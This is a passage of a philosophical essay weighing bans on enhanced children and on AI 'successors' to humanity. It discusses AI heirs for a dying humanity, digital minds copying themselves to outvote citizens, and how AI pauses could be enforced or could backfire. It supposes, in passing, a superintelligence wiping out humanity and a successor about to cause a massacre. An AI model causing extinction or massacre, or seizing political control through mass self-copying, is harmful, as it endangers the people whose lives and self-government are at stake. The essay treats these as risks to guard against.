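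A general ban would therefore be wrong. A limit on extreme enhancement might be permissible if there were good evidence that a few families would otherwise gain permanent power over everyone else. Reasonable people will disagree about how strong that evidence must be, because those families might already be in power by the time it was conclusive.

### A ban while humanity is dying out

Lavazza and Vilaça imagine that the earth becomes uninhabitable for all carbon-based life, and propose that we prepare silicon heirs to outlast us. Engineers would give an AI system the human dispositions most worth preserving and as much human knowledge as possible. They would not try to copy people's minds, which Lavazza and Vilaça think would be hard.

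The philosopher Walter Glannon questioned the proposal in a commentary. According to Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, he asked whether creating such beings could produce any value and whether they would be categorically different from us. He also asked whether creatures designed to choose rightly would be superior to humans, who have the freedom to do wrong.

They reply that even heirs who felt nothing could be witnesses to what humans had done, and might eventually make machines conscious or restart the processes that produced conscious life. To show that the heirs might not be so different from us, they cite experiments in which ChatGPT-4 resembled people from many countries in personality tests and in games about trust and fairness. They don't expect the heirs to be infallible, since the heirs would need some freedom to adapt to a changed planet. They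 concede to Glannon that machine learning can't guarantee the heirs would be much better than us.

The experiments show that a machine can respond as people do, but not that it is conscious and so able to inherit what we value. If our successors felt nothing, they could keep a record of the world, but no one would appreciate it unless they later produced conscious beings.

The last humans might still want heirs. According to a summary of Lenman's *On becoming extinct* (2002), it doesn't matter from an impersonal standpoint exactly when humanity ends, but people reasonably want successors who will think about them and their work. Unconscious machines would do little to satisfy that wish. The philosopher Sauchelli suggests that if some AIs could count as "some of us", a future in which only they survive might not always count as our extinction, though that would be little comfort to a woman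 who wanted grandchildren.

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler worries that the proposal accepts extinction too quickly and that the effort would be better spent preventing it. He also doubts that the proposal would help if a superintelligence caused the extinction, since the superintelligence might interfere with the heirs. A friendly AI powerful enough to protect the heirs could presumably have protected us too.

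Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, answer that people can try to prevent extinction while preparing successors. They want successors only if extinction proves unavoidable, and they point out that an AI built to save humanity could be unsafe too.

This is a fair answer to the charge of defeatism, since a family that buys fire insurance can still install a smoke alarm. But unlike insurance, the systems developed as humanity's heirs might cause the extinction they were meant to follow. That danger would be a good reason to restrict them while humanity could still be saved.

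If human extinction were certain, a ban on successors that would be switched on only after the last human had died would protect nobody. It would frustrate the wishes of dying people and might prevent everything of value that could still exist. Enforcing it would therefore be wrong, though nobody would have a duty to build the successors. Reasonable people could still disagree about whether extinction was certain and whether successors that could suffer should be left on a ruined planet with nobody to help them.

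### Action against successors that already exist

Successors that already exist can be wronged, and if they are persons, their rights determine how they may be treated. A government may defend people against these successors, but it may not kill the successors merely because it regrets allowing their creation.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving digital minds political rights, and expects them to become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions. This would be a problem if a successor could copy itself a million times the night before an election. A government could limit the creation of new successors without killing existing ones or violating their other rights. The usual reasons for leaving people free to have children would be weaker if one individual could make enough copies of itself to outvote a city.

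Reasonable people will disagree most when nobody knows whether a successor is a person. Deleting a successor that had an even chance of being a person, just to save electricity, would be like demolishing a house that had an even chance of having someone inside. But if the successor was about to cause a massacre, uncertainty about whether it was a person would be no reason not to stop it.

### How enforcement can make a permissible aim wrong

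A government may pursue a legitimate aim in the wrong way. China had a legitimate aim in slowing its population growth, but its one-child policy led officials to force women to have abortions. In 1983 alone, doctors sterilised about 20 million people, many against their will. A ban on enhanced children could lead to similar abuses if officials tested every pregnancy.

Enforcement is proportionate if it reduces the danger, no milder measure would reduce it as much, and the harm it causes is not excessive compared with the harm it prevents. A zealous official could use the last condition to excuse almost anything, because even a slight reduction in the risk of human extinction would save millions of lives on average. But some acts, such as torturing a researcher's children to make him talk, remain wrong however many lives are at stake.

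Rules for artificial successors could begin fairly gently, with inspectors visiting factories and data centres rather than people's homes. Aguirre points out that only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so governments could enforce limits through those companies and have some of the limits built into the chips.

A ban that a few inspectors could enforce in its first decade might require a police state by its fifth. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause until people could run dangerous systems on ordinary computers. The government would then have to monitor private computers or give up the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares would also ban research into better algorithms, which would slow this progress but restrict what scientists may study and publish. The risk of increasingly intrusive enforcement is another reason to review a ban regularly.

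Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes, and governments might accuse one another of cheating. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes. It is hard to avoid all of them together, because a ban strict enough to deter cheating needs the kind of power that can become tyrannical.

If the United States and China were level in AI, so that neither could easily pause alone, Bostrom suggests that both might suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. Agreements like this avoid many of the dangers of a permanent worldwide ban, but they offer less protection if safe successors turn out to be decades away.

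### Common errors

The value of a good successor doesn't make every successor valuable, though people often argue as if it did. Erler reports that Lavazza and Vilaça suggested that a superintelligence that had wiped out humanity might be a reasonably satisfactory successor. He replies that a system designed only as an effective tool would be unlikely to have the qualities they wanted in a successor.

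Comparing the best version of one policy with the ordinary version of another is also a mistake. Bentham's Bulldog compares a handover "done correctly" with a future in which humans muddle along as usual. Supporters of a ban do the same when they compare a wise and honest world authority with a reckless race between companies. A fair comparison would include botched handovers and corrupt authorities.

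Not building successors avoids one danger, but people will still die of cancer and might die in a nuclear war or a pandemic, so many people are wrong to treat it as the safe choice. A ban only leaves patients with a danger they already faced, which is why it is also a mistake to treat every death during the ban as a killing by the government, as others do.

People on both sides treat a conclusion about one case as if it applied to all of them. But if a permanent ban would be wrong, a five-year halt might still be permissible. And even if we may refuse to build artificial successors, it doesn't follow that we may stop parents from having clever children, or switch off a successor that already has plans for the future.
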